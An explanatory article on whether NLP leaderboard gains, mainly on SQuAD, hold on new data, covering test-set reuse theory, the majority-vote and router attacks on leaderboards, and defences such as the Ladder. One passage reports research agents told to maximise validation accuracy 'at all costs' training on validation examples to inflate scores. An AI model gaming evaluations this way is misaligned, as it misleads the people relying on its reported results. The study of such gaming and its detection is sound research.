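# Benchmark-specific overfitting in NLP: do gains reported on popular leaderboards hold on other datasets?

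## SQuAD, its leaderboard and what a reported gain claims

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that works on getting computers to read, write and answer questions in human language. Researchers mostly measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with training data, test data and a scoring rule, so anyone can compare a new model with an old one on equal terms. Many benchmarks have a leaderboard, a public ranking of submissions by score. In a typical paper of the past decade, researchers change something in a model, show that it now scores a point or so higher on a popular leaderboard, and present the change as an advance.

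The worry about benchmark-specific overfitting is that such a change helps only on that benchmark. In *Do people “cheat” by overfitting test data* (2020), Reiter recalled asking a speech-recognition researcher, some twenty years earlier, why speech systems were improving so slowly when lots of people were publishing 1% improvements, which together should have greatly reduced the error rate. The researcher replied that most of the published gains came from overfitting the test data. Reiter had come to suspect the same of NLP. He had no measurements to support this impression, but researchers can test it, and much of the testing has used a single reading-comprehension benchmark.

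### How SQuAD works

To build SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia and split them into paragraphs. They paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) $9 an hour to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. They asked workers to use their own words and blocked copying from the paragraph. This produced 107,785 questions, each with an answer that is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the paragraph.

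One SQuAD passage explains that precipitation forms when droplets collide with other drops or ice crystals "within a cloud". The question is "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?" and the answer is "within a cloud". A system gets no list of options and has to choose from every possible span in the passage.

SQuAD's makers split the articles at random into training (80%), development (10%) and test (10%) sets. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) reports that version 1.1, the version used for most of the leaderboard's history, has 87,599 training, 10,570 development and 9,533 test questions. Models learn from the training set. Researchers use the public development set to check their work and choose between variants, while Stanford keeps the test set hidden.

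SQuAD has two scores. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The scoring script first strips punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and it ignores word order. Precision, P, is then the share of the system's words that appear in the reference, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

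F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a system answers "a cloud" to the question above. After stripping, the script compares "cloud" with "within cloud". Precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, and EM is 0. Extra crowdworkers answered each development and test question, so each has several reference answers, and the script keeps the best match. If one of those workers had highlighted only "a cloud", both scores would be 1. The leaderboard shows the average over all questions, out of 100, so one point of EM on the test set is about 95 questions.

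### The contest, 2016 to 2023

To enter, a team uploads its program and Stanford runs it on the hidden questions. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017), in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, counted more than 17 teams in the first ten months. The first score to beat was an F1 of 51.0, set by the dataset makers' logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier). By the end of August 2016, a neural network from Singapore Management University had reached 70.7.

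The published human score for version 1.1 is 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1. On Stanford's official leaderboard, the first entry above the human EM is r-net+, from Microsoft Research Asia, with 82.65 on 3 January 2018. Alibaba's SLQA+ followed two days later. Both were almost three points short on F1. Microsoft's nlnet passed the human F1 that September, and within two weeks Google's BERT, a network trained on large amounts of ordinary text before any SQuAD questions, had raised the record to 93.2. The top entry, ANNA from LG AI Research, dates from July 2021 and has an F1 of 95.7.

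Passing the human score on SQuAD means less than it sounds, because the score depends heavily on how it is measured. Rajpurkar (2017) explains in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset* that the score comes from treating one crowdworker's answer as the prediction and comparing it with the other workers' answers. Most mismatches concern how many words to highlight. If one worker marks "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", the pair gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.67, although both understood the passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues later conceded that the score probably understates human accuracy. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, used another method and measured human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, practised on 500 training examples and then answered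 about a thousand development questions themselves. They averaged 95.1, which is about fourteen points higher than the *NewsQA* figure and level with the best system they tested.

By 2018 SQuAD's makers also doubted the task itself. Every question in version 1.1 has an answer in the passage, so a system can do well by picking whichever span looks most related to the question. SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to look answerable and made sure the passage contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty. The passage mentions the treaty without naming it, but does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. On unanswerable questions, a system scores 1 for declining to answer and 0 for anything else.

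The strongest model design that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried had an F1 of 85.8 when trained and tested on version 1.1, and 66.3 when trained and tested on 2.0. A model that declined every question would have scored 48.9 on 2.0. In March 2019, within ten months of the first 2.0 entries, a combination of BERT-based models passed both human scores, the F1 by about 0.02 points.

SQuAD is finished as a contest. The top entries on both versions date from 2021, and as of May 2024 the newest entries of any rank were from September 2023. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software repositories, lists October 2023 as the last update to the site's code. Attention has moved to language models and harder material. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), a survey of papers from 2020 to 2025, describes a shift from basic language skills to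 complex reasoning. SQuAD is now mostly useful as a case study, because other researchers can rerun its years of dated submissions on new data.

### How much research rests on a few datasets

How much this matters depends on how many papers rely on SQuAD and similar datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how concentrated dataset use is, using Papers With Code, a community-edited catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. For each of 133 research communities, each formed around a task such as sentiment analysis, they computed a Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. Here 0 means that a community's papers use all its datasets equally, and 1 means that they all use the same one. By 2020 the median was 0.60, just under South Africa's figure for income, which is the highest of any country. After adjusting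 for the size and age of each community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

The upward trend in concentration was weaker in NLP, and even its direction depended on the choice of statistical model. NLP communities also build more of their own datasets and borrow fewer from other tasks. The evidence that NLP research is concentrated looks stronger than the evidence that it was becoming more so. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found, using the same catalogue, that the most popular 10% of NLP datasets appear in as many papers as the other 90%. The catalogue has gaps and leans towards recent work, though Koch and colleagues found that the papers it misses tend to have little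 impact.

A flaw in one dataset can mislead many papers if they all rely on it. This concentration isn't evidence of overfitting, because researchers need shared tests to compare methods, and a dataset may be popular because it is good.

### What has to hold, and where

A leaderboard gain is a difference between two scores, and its meaning depends on whether they describe systems or modelling approaches. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines the terms formally. A benchmark is a pair of datasets, one for training and one for testing. A system is a function with fixed parameters that maps inputs to outputs, here a passage and a question to an answer. A modelling approach, or method, is an architecture plus a training procedure, and it takes in a training set and returns a system. The same approach therefore produces a different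 system when trained on SQuAD than when trained on questions about the news. The 85.8 and 66.3 above are the scores of two systems produced by one approach.

Leaderboards rank systems. The authors of a paper usually want credit for the approach, and that is also what other researchers will borrow.

Suppose a team adds a component to its model and its F1 on SQuAD rises from 85 to 86. "The gain holds" could mean that the new system also beats the old one on new questions written by similar crowdworkers about other Wikipedia articles. If it doesn't, the gain was an accident of the particular 9,533 questions in the test set.

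A reported gain could also mean that the system keeps its lead on other kinds of text, such as newspaper stories or product reviews, without further training. Testing on such text involves distribution shift, a difference in kind between the test data and a model's training data. Anyone planning to use the system will care most about this meaning.

Or it could mean that the component still helps after retraining on another dataset. To test this, the team trains new systems with the same two approaches on the other dataset's training questions and compares them on its test questions. Liu and colleagues run this comparison for many approaches and check how closely two benchmarks agree on the ranking. They call this agreement concurrence.

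A system's scores can drop on other data without shrinking its lead over a rival. Both systems might lose twenty points on product reviews, for example, and still be one point apart in the same order. Systems trained only on SQuAD are also well known to do poorly on other question-answering benchmarks. This is a real limitation, but it is very little evidence about whether the approach behind such a system would beat its rivals if all of them were retrained.

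Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), drew on 107 earlier critiques from across machine learning to sort these problems more broadly into failures of internal and external validity. Internal validity concerns whether a comparison on a single benchmark is sound. Threats to it include weak baselines, a test set too small to separate two models, overuse of one test set, and contamination, where test questions or near copies of them appear in a model's training data. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs for image classification, 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set, and removing them cut model performance by as much as 14% in relative terms. External validity concerns whether progress on one benchmark carries over to other benchmarks or to the real task it stands for, which even an internally valid gain may not do. Liao and colleagues found that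 over 65% of a sample of 103 machine-learning papers evaluated on three datasets or fewer, which gives readers little evidence for judging external validity.

### Splitting up a drop in score

When someone does write a new test set and a system does worse on it, there is more than one possible culprit. Miller and colleagues separate them with a piece of bookkeeping from earlier work on image classifiers. Call the old test set S and the new one S′. Each is a finite sample from a much larger pool of possible questions: D for the old set and D′ for the new. Write L for a system's average error, so that lower is better. Then

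L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

This is true by arithmetic, since the middle quantities cancel. The use of it is that each bracket has its own meaning.

L(S) − L(D), the adaptivity gap, is the error on the old test questions minus the error on the whole pool they came from. If researchers picked the system partly because earlier results on S looked good, its error on S will be misleadingly low and this term will be negative, which is called adaptive overfitting. Contamination would also show up in this term, but through the training data rather than the choice of model.

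L(D) − L(D′) is the distribution gap, the effect of moving from one pool of questions to another. A large gap does not necessarily mean that the system has a defect, because the new pool might be harder for everyone. This is why Miller and colleagues also had people answer the new questions.

L(D′) − L(S′) is the sampling gap (their term is "generalization gap"), the difference due to chance in which questions were drawn for the new test set. Nobody used S′ to choose the system, so ordinary statistics can bound this gap. With thousands of questions it is small, about 0.6 F1 points either way on their new Wikipedia set.

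Suppose a system's error is 10 points on S, 11 on D, 15 on D′ and 15.5 on S′. The total difference of −5.5 splits into −1 for adaptivity, −4 for distribution and −0.5 for sampling. An experimenter sees only the 10 and the 15.5, so with one system they cannot tell how much of the increase in error comes from overuse of the old test set and how much from a change in the questions.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, got around this by testing many models from different years. Later models follow more rounds of tuning against the same test set, so they should have overfitted it more. If overfitting causes the drop, the drop should be larger for newer models. In the extreme case, scores on S would keep rising after performance on the wider pool had stopped improving. If newer models keep their full lead on the new questions, a change of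 distribution is the more likely cause of the drop.

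## How reusing one test set can inflate scores

A benchmark like SQuAD scores every submission on the same hidden questions for years. How much this inflates scores depends mostly on whether researchers use earlier scores to decide what to submit next.

### Models chosen in advance

Suppose a researcher chooses k models before seeing any test scores, then runs all of them on the n test questions. Each score will differ a little from the model's true accuracy on the whole pool of possible questions. With enough models, one will probably score above its true accuracy by chance, and that model is likely to rank near the top of the leaderboard.

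Two standard steps limit how lucky it can get. By Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result about averages of independent quantities, the probability that a single score is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). The probability that at least one of k scores is off by that much is at most k times as large, a step that statisticians call the union bound. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take this as their starting point for leaderboards. If we set the total probability to a small number δ and solve for ε, we get

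ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

and with probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores lie within ε of the truth.

On SQuAD's 9,533 test questions, with δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 points for a single model, 2.1 points for 100 models and 2.6 points for 10,000. Going from 100 models to 10,000 widens the margin by only half a point because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of models. The real margins are probably a bit wider, because the formula treats questions as independent draws and SQuAD's test questions come in groups from about fifty articles. But a comparison between two models is usually more precise than either score alone, since both are tested on the same questions and an easy set raises both scores.

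### Why looking at the scores breaks the guarantee

Researchers choose each change after seeing how the last one scored, and they keep the changes that raise the score. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the general study of this problem. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a model chosen independently of the test questions. Once a researcher keeps a change because it raised the test score, the model depends on those questions, including their accidental features, and the inequality no longer applies. Hiding the test set doesn't prevent this dependence, because the scores carry information about the answers.

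When a researcher can use earlier scores to choose the next model, the union bound has to cover every model they might have submitted, whatever those scores were. Under exact match, a test of n questions has n + 1 possible scores. The researcher might respond to each score with a different model, so there are n + 1 possible second submissions, (n + 1)² possible third submissions, and so on. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) puts the total at up to (n + 1)^(k−1) for k rounds. Replacing k with that number in the formula above gives a margin of 22 points for 100 submissions to SQuAD, compared with 2.1 points for 100 models chosen in advance.

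The margin grows from roughly √(log k / n) to √(k / n), ignoring a logarithmic factor. This is only a worst-case limit, so there may be no overfitting at all. But a simple method can produce inflation of this order.

### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a test with yes/no answers. The attacker never reads a question. They submit k random lists of answers and keep those that get at least half the answers right. For each question, their final submission uses the most common answer among the kept lists. In a slightly stronger variant, the attacker also keeps the low-scoring lists but flips every answer in them, so a list that was 49% right becomes 51% right.

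Suppose there are n = 10,000 questions and k = 1,000 lists. A random list gets 5,000 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The lists that score above half get about 5,040 right on average, or 50.4%. That margin is luck, but it still makes each list slightly informative about these particular 10,000 answers. Once the lists that scored below half are flipped, all 1,000 score about 50.4%. On any one question, the attacker can then expect about 504 correct votes out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 16, so the majority is right about 60% of the time.

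So the final submission scores near 60% on the reused test but does no better than chance on new questions. Without flipping, about 500 lists remain and the vote scores about 57%. When k is much smaller than n, the inflation with flipping is roughly 0.32 × √(k/n), so quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the inflation.

The formula for models chosen in advance gives a margin of error of 2.3 points for this many submissions and questions. The scores of the 1,000 random lists will almost certainly all fall within that margin. The last submission is the only one that depends on earlier scores, and its score is off by ten points.

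Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard scores. The final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but near 50% on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores helps little unless the rounding is very coarse. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded to five decimal places, but the attack provably works despite rounding errors of up to 1/√n for n answers, or about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000.

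### The Ladder

One defence is to give researchers less exact feedback. Dwork and colleagues add random noise to each score, using methods from differential privacy, which studies how to publish statistics about a dataset without revealing much about any single record. A researcher who can't learn much about any single test question can't tailor a model to it. To keep scores equally accurate over k adaptive submissions, the test set then needs to grow roughly as √k, rather than in proportion to k as it does with exact scores.

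Blum and Hardt's own defence, the Ladder, uses the fact that a leaderboard only has to get the best score right. The organiser picks a step size η and then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a best error of infinity.
2. Compute the new submission's error on the test set.
3. If this error is below the current best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, publish it, and make it the new best.
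4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Suppose η is one point and the best error so far is 15. A team whose model has an error of 14.6 sees only "15" and learns that it has not clearly improved on the best error. A team whose model has an error of 13.8 sees "14".

An error rate can fall by η only about 1/η times before it reaches zero, so a contest's history can be described by a short list of when each record was set and its value. There are far fewer such histories than the (n + 1)^(k−1) from before, and a union bound over them shows that the published best score is off by at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound again depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm. The drawbacks are that the error shrinks with the cube root of the test size instead of the square root, and that a team with a real improvement smaller than η gets no credit for it. *Climbing a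 shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the dependence on test size from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) with a randomised version, though no method can achieve an error below the order of √(log k / n).

The majority-vote attack gains very little against the Ladder. Even with no minimum step, only seven or eight of 1,000 random lists set a new record on average, so the attacker has only those useful lists to combine instead of all 1,000.

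Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size from the statistical uncertainty. The only changes in the top ten were a few swaps between fifth and eighth place. They had already found little overfitting in that contest, so the replay shows that the Ladder did no harm there, but not that it corrected any overfitting.

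### What happened on Kaggle

In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a test set causes overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested this claim in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), using 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

Kaggle is well suited to the question because it splits each test set in two. Contestants submit answers for the whole set but see only their score on the public part, and the private part decides the winner. If the split is random, both parts have the same distribution, so any difference between the public and private scores is due to adaptive overfitting or chance.

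In 33 of the 34 contests that Kaggle scored by accuracy, the submissions' public and private scores lay close to the line where the two are equal. The organisers of the remaining contest confirmed that its split was not properly random. The best submissions should be the most overfitted, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% in each contest, where the gaps were typically below one point. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, which had 24,532 submissions, the leading entries' public scores were about one point higher than their private scores. Of the five contests with large average differences, three had very small test sets and a fourth had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, which is slightly more than SQuAD's has.

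This is good evidence against inflation on the scale of the majority-vote attack, but it doesn't rule out small amounts. A stricter test found more large gaps between public and private scores than chance should produce, especially among the top submissions. However, that test treats submissions as independent, and many contestants use the same software libraries. Roelofs and colleagues could not put error bars on the scores in the 86 contests with other scoring rules. Even a one-point error in a model's accuracy is as large as the whole gain that many NLP papers report.

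### Why ordinary research seems to overfit less

This is probably because researchers aren't trying to attack the test set, but that doesn't explain which aspects of their behaviour protect them or when the protection might fail. There are several more specific explanations, which could all be true.

One factor that can limit score inflation from reusing a test set is that researchers mostly submit similar models. Mania and colleagues took 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, and checked how often two models were both right or both wrong on the same image. If the models made their mistakes independently, this would happen for about 62% of images. The average over the 2,145 pairs was 85%. When two models agree this much, an unusual draw of test images raises or lowers both scores together, so the second model adds few new chances of a high score by luck.

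Under the ordinary union bound, researchers can test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images before the margin of error exceeds one percentage point. Accounting for similarity between the models allows four times as many. But both figures assume that the models were chosen in advance, in which case reusing the test set was never much of a problem. When researchers choose models based on earlier test results, a theorem by Mania and colleagues helps only if all the models they might have submitted are similar enough, and nobody can observe all of those models.

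Another explanation is that reusing a test set can inflate scores less when each question has more possible answers. The majority-vote attack works on yes/no questions because a random guess is right half the time, and the worst-case inflation for such tests is of order √(k/n). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proved that with m possible answers, the worst-case inflation is at most of order √(k log(n) / (mn)) or k/n, whichever is larger, ignoring further logarithmic factors. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) then determined how much overfitting is possible for any number of answers.

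This should help SQuAD a great deal, since a 120-word passage contains 7,260 possible spans. But the theorem assumes the attacker has no idea which answer is right. Feldman and colleagues also tried using a good model to narrow the candidates first. A decent SQuAD system could often cut the thousands of spans to two plausible ones, such as "a cloud" and "within a cloud", which would bring the attacker close to the yes/no case again.

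Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may protect themselves by paying attention only to new records. A team that uses the test set only to check whether its latest model clearly beats the previous best, and ignores the exact scores of models that don't, is in effect running the Ladder by hand.

### Short descriptions and research agents

The remaining explanation is that successful methods are easy to describe. A researcher may have looked at hundreds of scores, but what survives is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a training schedule. If a short message is enough to rebuild the model, then the model can't contain much information about the accidents of the test set. The formula is the same as for models chosen in advance, with the number of possible messages |M| in place of k:

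ε = √( ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n) )

This was hard to test on people, because no one can make a researcher forget the scores they have seen. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested it on research agents, language models that write code, train models and decide what to try next. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus on eight datasets for tasks including image recognition, sentiment analysis and language modelling. An "explorer" agent improved a model over up to several hundred rounds, receiving a validation-set score after each one. Another agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model from the prompt and the training data, without the explorer's code or the validation set.

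Bertran and colleagues did this at 41 points where an explorer had set a new record. At 38 of them, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it. The failures were on the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With an empty prompt, the fresh agent only matched the explorer's first attempt, so it needed the 32 tokens to do better. One explorer had made about thirty unusual choices in training a small language model, and its strategy could be compressed to 16 tokens but not to 8.

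They also limited the explorer's feedback to one bit per submission, which showed only whether the model had set a new record. On all eight datasets, it still did as well as or slightly better than explorers that saw full scores. With at most 50 submissions and 7 records, there are about 14 million possible histories before the last record. The bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so the margin is only 4.7 points on 5,000 validation examples. A sharper version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification datasets, and the actual gaps to fresh data were between 0 and 1.9 points.

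The one-bit result gives the stronger guarantee because it covers the explorer's own models. The prompt result covers only the rebuilt models, and its guarantee is loose. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that the margin on a test of SQuAD's size would be 14 points. Bertran and colleagues treat prompt length as a rough measure of how much information an agent took from the validation set. The language model may also have already seen some of these well-known datasets, or papers about what works on them, which would make short prompts look more sufficient than they are. Datasets newer than the model would be a better test.

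Bertran and colleagues also checked that this explanation fails when overfitting does occur. They gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels to it. The explorers often trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts reproduced none of these 38 results, and failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. Failed reproduction is therefore a useful sign of blatant cheating. It is less clear whether it would detect slow, unintentional overfitting, because the ordinary runs produced hardly any.

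### Leaderboards with many scores

The argument from new records depends on there being a single record to beat. Many leaderboards for language models report separate scores for several tasks, and users care about different tasks. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) asked what happens to the Ladder's guarantee when a leaderboard has d scores and must show the best model so far for any weighting of those scores.

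Three models might have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks. The second model beats the first if the tasks count equally, and the third beats both if only the second task counts. Each model sets a record under some weighting, so the Ladder gives each one an informative score when it arrives. The number of models that can set records in this way grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

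For any fixed d, the test size needed for k submissions at a given accuracy grows as log k, as it does for models chosen in advance. But once d reaches the order of log k, the test size grows as √k, as it would if the leaderboard had to score every submission accurately. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. Allouah and Duchi prove that the √k growth remains even if the leaderboard reveals only the name of an approximately best model.

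Allouah and Duchi then attacked archived results from four language-model leaderboards. For each leaderboard, they picked two existing models with complementary strengths and built thousands of "routers", which each use a random rule to decide which of the two models answers each question. The routers serve the same purpose as the random answer lists in Blum and Hardt's attack. Using feedback on one part of the benchmark's questions, they combined the promising routers by majority vote and submitted the result. They then scored the combined router on questions held back from the attack.

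They compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it was a new record. With task scores, the attacker saw a router's results on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. The score gap in the table is the 90th percentile, across 250 trials, of the largest difference during the attack between the published best score and the best score on held-back questions. A false winner is a final router that came first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-back ones.

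| Leaderboard | Score gap in points, task scores | Score gap in points, single score | False winners, task scores | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |

No router came first on the held-back questions in any trial. Task scores made the attack more effective on every leaderboard, but even the single score produced false winners in about half of the trials on average. A minimum step like the Ladder's η helps. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut false winners to 8.4% with a single score, but only to 66.8% with task scores.

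These attacks used 32,768 submissions (2,048 on LiveBench), all designed to exploit the feedback. Allouah and Duchi say that they have found a vulnerability and don't know how often ordinary development runs into it. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons developers respond to and testing whether the resulting gains hold on new questions. Real models may also be too similar to take turns setting records in the way the theory allows. SQuAD reports two closely related scores, so the result matters much less for SQuAD than for leaderboards that cover many tasks. It also means that reassuring evidence from single-score contests, including most of the Kaggle evidence, may not apply to those leaderboards.

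### Tuning on the test set on purpose

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures the effect of a fairly common practice, choosing hyperparameters on the same data used to report the final score. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Textbooks tell researchers to choose them on a separate validation set, but many don't, often because a benchmark's test answers are secret. For example, the developers of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, picked their best version on the public development set of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and reported their score on that same set.

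Fregonara and colleagues used two small image benchmarks and three GLUE tasks: RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). In each run, they drew a new random split into training, validation and test sets, picked 30 random combinations of settings, and trained a model with each. They then compared the test score of the model that did best on the validation set with the highest test score of any model in that run. They did 30 runs for each of eight architectures on each of the five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

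The model picked on the test set can never score lower there than the properly tuned model, because it was chosen for its score on that set. The table gives the average gain in accuracy, as a range over the eight architectures, and how much the accuracy of the properly tuned models varied from run to run.

| Task | Examples in total | Gain from tuning on the test set, in points | Run-to-run standard deviation, in points | Runs with no gain |
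|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,767 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 2.7 | 25.8% |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 12.9% |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 20.0% |

The gain was statistically significant for every architecture on every benchmark, but it was usually smaller than the run-to-run noise. The exceptions were four architectures on MRPC and one on RTE. On CIFAR-10, the gain was below 0.2 points, and nearly half of the runs showed none, almost always because the same settings scored best on both sets. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on newly collected images, the gain was indistinguishable from noise.

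The choice of tuning set barely changed the rankings. On RTE and both image benchmarks, the eight architectures came in the same order either way. On each of MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent architectures swapped places, but the gap between them was much smaller than the run-to-run noise. The best architecture stayed the same on all five benchmarks. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the taboo against tuning on the test set is overdone and that researchers should openly report doing so.

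This holds only if everyone tunes on the test set. On MRPC, Microsoft's DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by 86.2 to 86.0 when both were tuned properly. RoBERTa tuned on the test set scored 87.1, so a paper that compared this score with that of a properly tuned DeBERTa would report a gain of almost a point for the weaker model. The comparison with run-to-run noise also understates the problem with test-set tuning. Noise can raise or lower a score and shrinks when researchers average over more runs, while tuning on the test set always raises the score.

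The experiment covers one random search with 30 tries. People who adjust their settings by hand in response to each score could overfit more, and so could a field that reuses one test set for years and publishes mainly the successes. For SQuAD, researchers can measure that accumulated effect directly by running the old submissions on newly written questions.

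## SQuAD systems on new questions and new sources of text

In 2020, Miller and colleagues tested more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on new questions. They also ran the systems on newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews, to see whether a lead on SQuAD carries over to other kinds of text. The results are now dated, because the systems are from 2016 to 2020 and could only pick answers out of passages, unlike today's general-purpose language models.

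### How the new test sets were made

SQuAD's creators supplied their code, and Miller and colleagues closely followed the original procedure. For the Wikipedia set, they drew 48 new articles at random from SQuAD's list of 10,000 and used the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. The other sets use New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The passages in all four sets match SQuAD's in length.

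Crowdworkers wrote and answered the questions with the same instructions and web interface as in 2016, for the same pay, adjusted for inflation. The two small changes were that recruitment moved to another platform because the original had closed, and that each worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. All four sets used the same procedure, so any large difference between them should come from the text and the questions workers asked about it.

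Miller and colleagues reran the submissions with their original parameters and settings. Three of the researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each new set. The table shows how many F1 points the systems and the people lost compared with SQuAD. It also gives the slope of a straight line fitted through all the systems, which is the F1 points gained on the new set for each point gained on SQuAD.

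| New test set | Questions | Average drop, systems | Average drop, people | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

### New questions about Wikipedia

On a graph of each system's score on the new Wikipedia questions against its SQuAD score, the points lie close to a straight line all the way to the top of the leaderboard. The SQuAD scores account for 99% of the variation in the new scores. If the later gains on SQuAD came from adaptive overfitting, the points would form a curve that flattens among the best systems.

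The slope of 0.92 means that better systems lost slightly more, which could be a sign of overfitting. BiDAF, a popular neural network from 2016, lost 0.7 points. BERT-Large, the bigger of BERT's two standard sizes, lost 1.9, and the top system, XLNet, lost 2.7. But people also lost 2.7 points, and they had not been tuned to the old test set. A more likely explanation is that more of the new questions have faulty or debatable reference answers. Such questions lower a good reader's score more than a poor reader's, because the poor reader would have missed many of them anyway. On a cleaned subset of 5,574 questions, the systems scored 0.86 points higher on average.

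At least for SQuAD, this test rules out overfitting to the test data as the source of most of the published gains. It can't rule out a few tenths of a point of overfitting, and it wouldn't detect inflation that affected all systems equally.

Development and test scores also lie close to a line, with a slope of 0.97, even though overfitting should be worse on the public development set, which researchers consult far more often. The only three systems that stood apart from the line had been trained on the development questions, so plotting scores this way can reveal that a system has already seen the answers. One of the three, XLNet-123++, scored 94.9 on the hidden test and 92.3 on the new Wikipedia questions. The similarly named XLNet-123 scored 94.9 and 92.2, so training on the development set seems to have made little difference to performance on unseen Wikipedia questions.

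A good fit across 100 systems doesn't guarantee that any particular small gain is real. A system called MARS had single-model versions submitted in May, June and September. The June version beat the May version by 0.3 points on SQuAD and was also slightly better on all four new test sets. The September version gained another 0.3 points on SQuAD but was worse than the June version on every new set, by about 1.4 points on Wikipedia and 3.4 on Amazon. This is an extreme case, since no other system fell as far in the Wikipedia ranking, and the cause is unknown.

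### Newspapers, Reddit and product reviews

The systems lost only 3.8 points on average on New York Times articles, but they lost 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, where people lost about 3. The new questions may be a little harder for everyone, but this explains only a small part of the drop. Exact match fell further, by 20.0 points on Reddit and 24.8 on Amazon.

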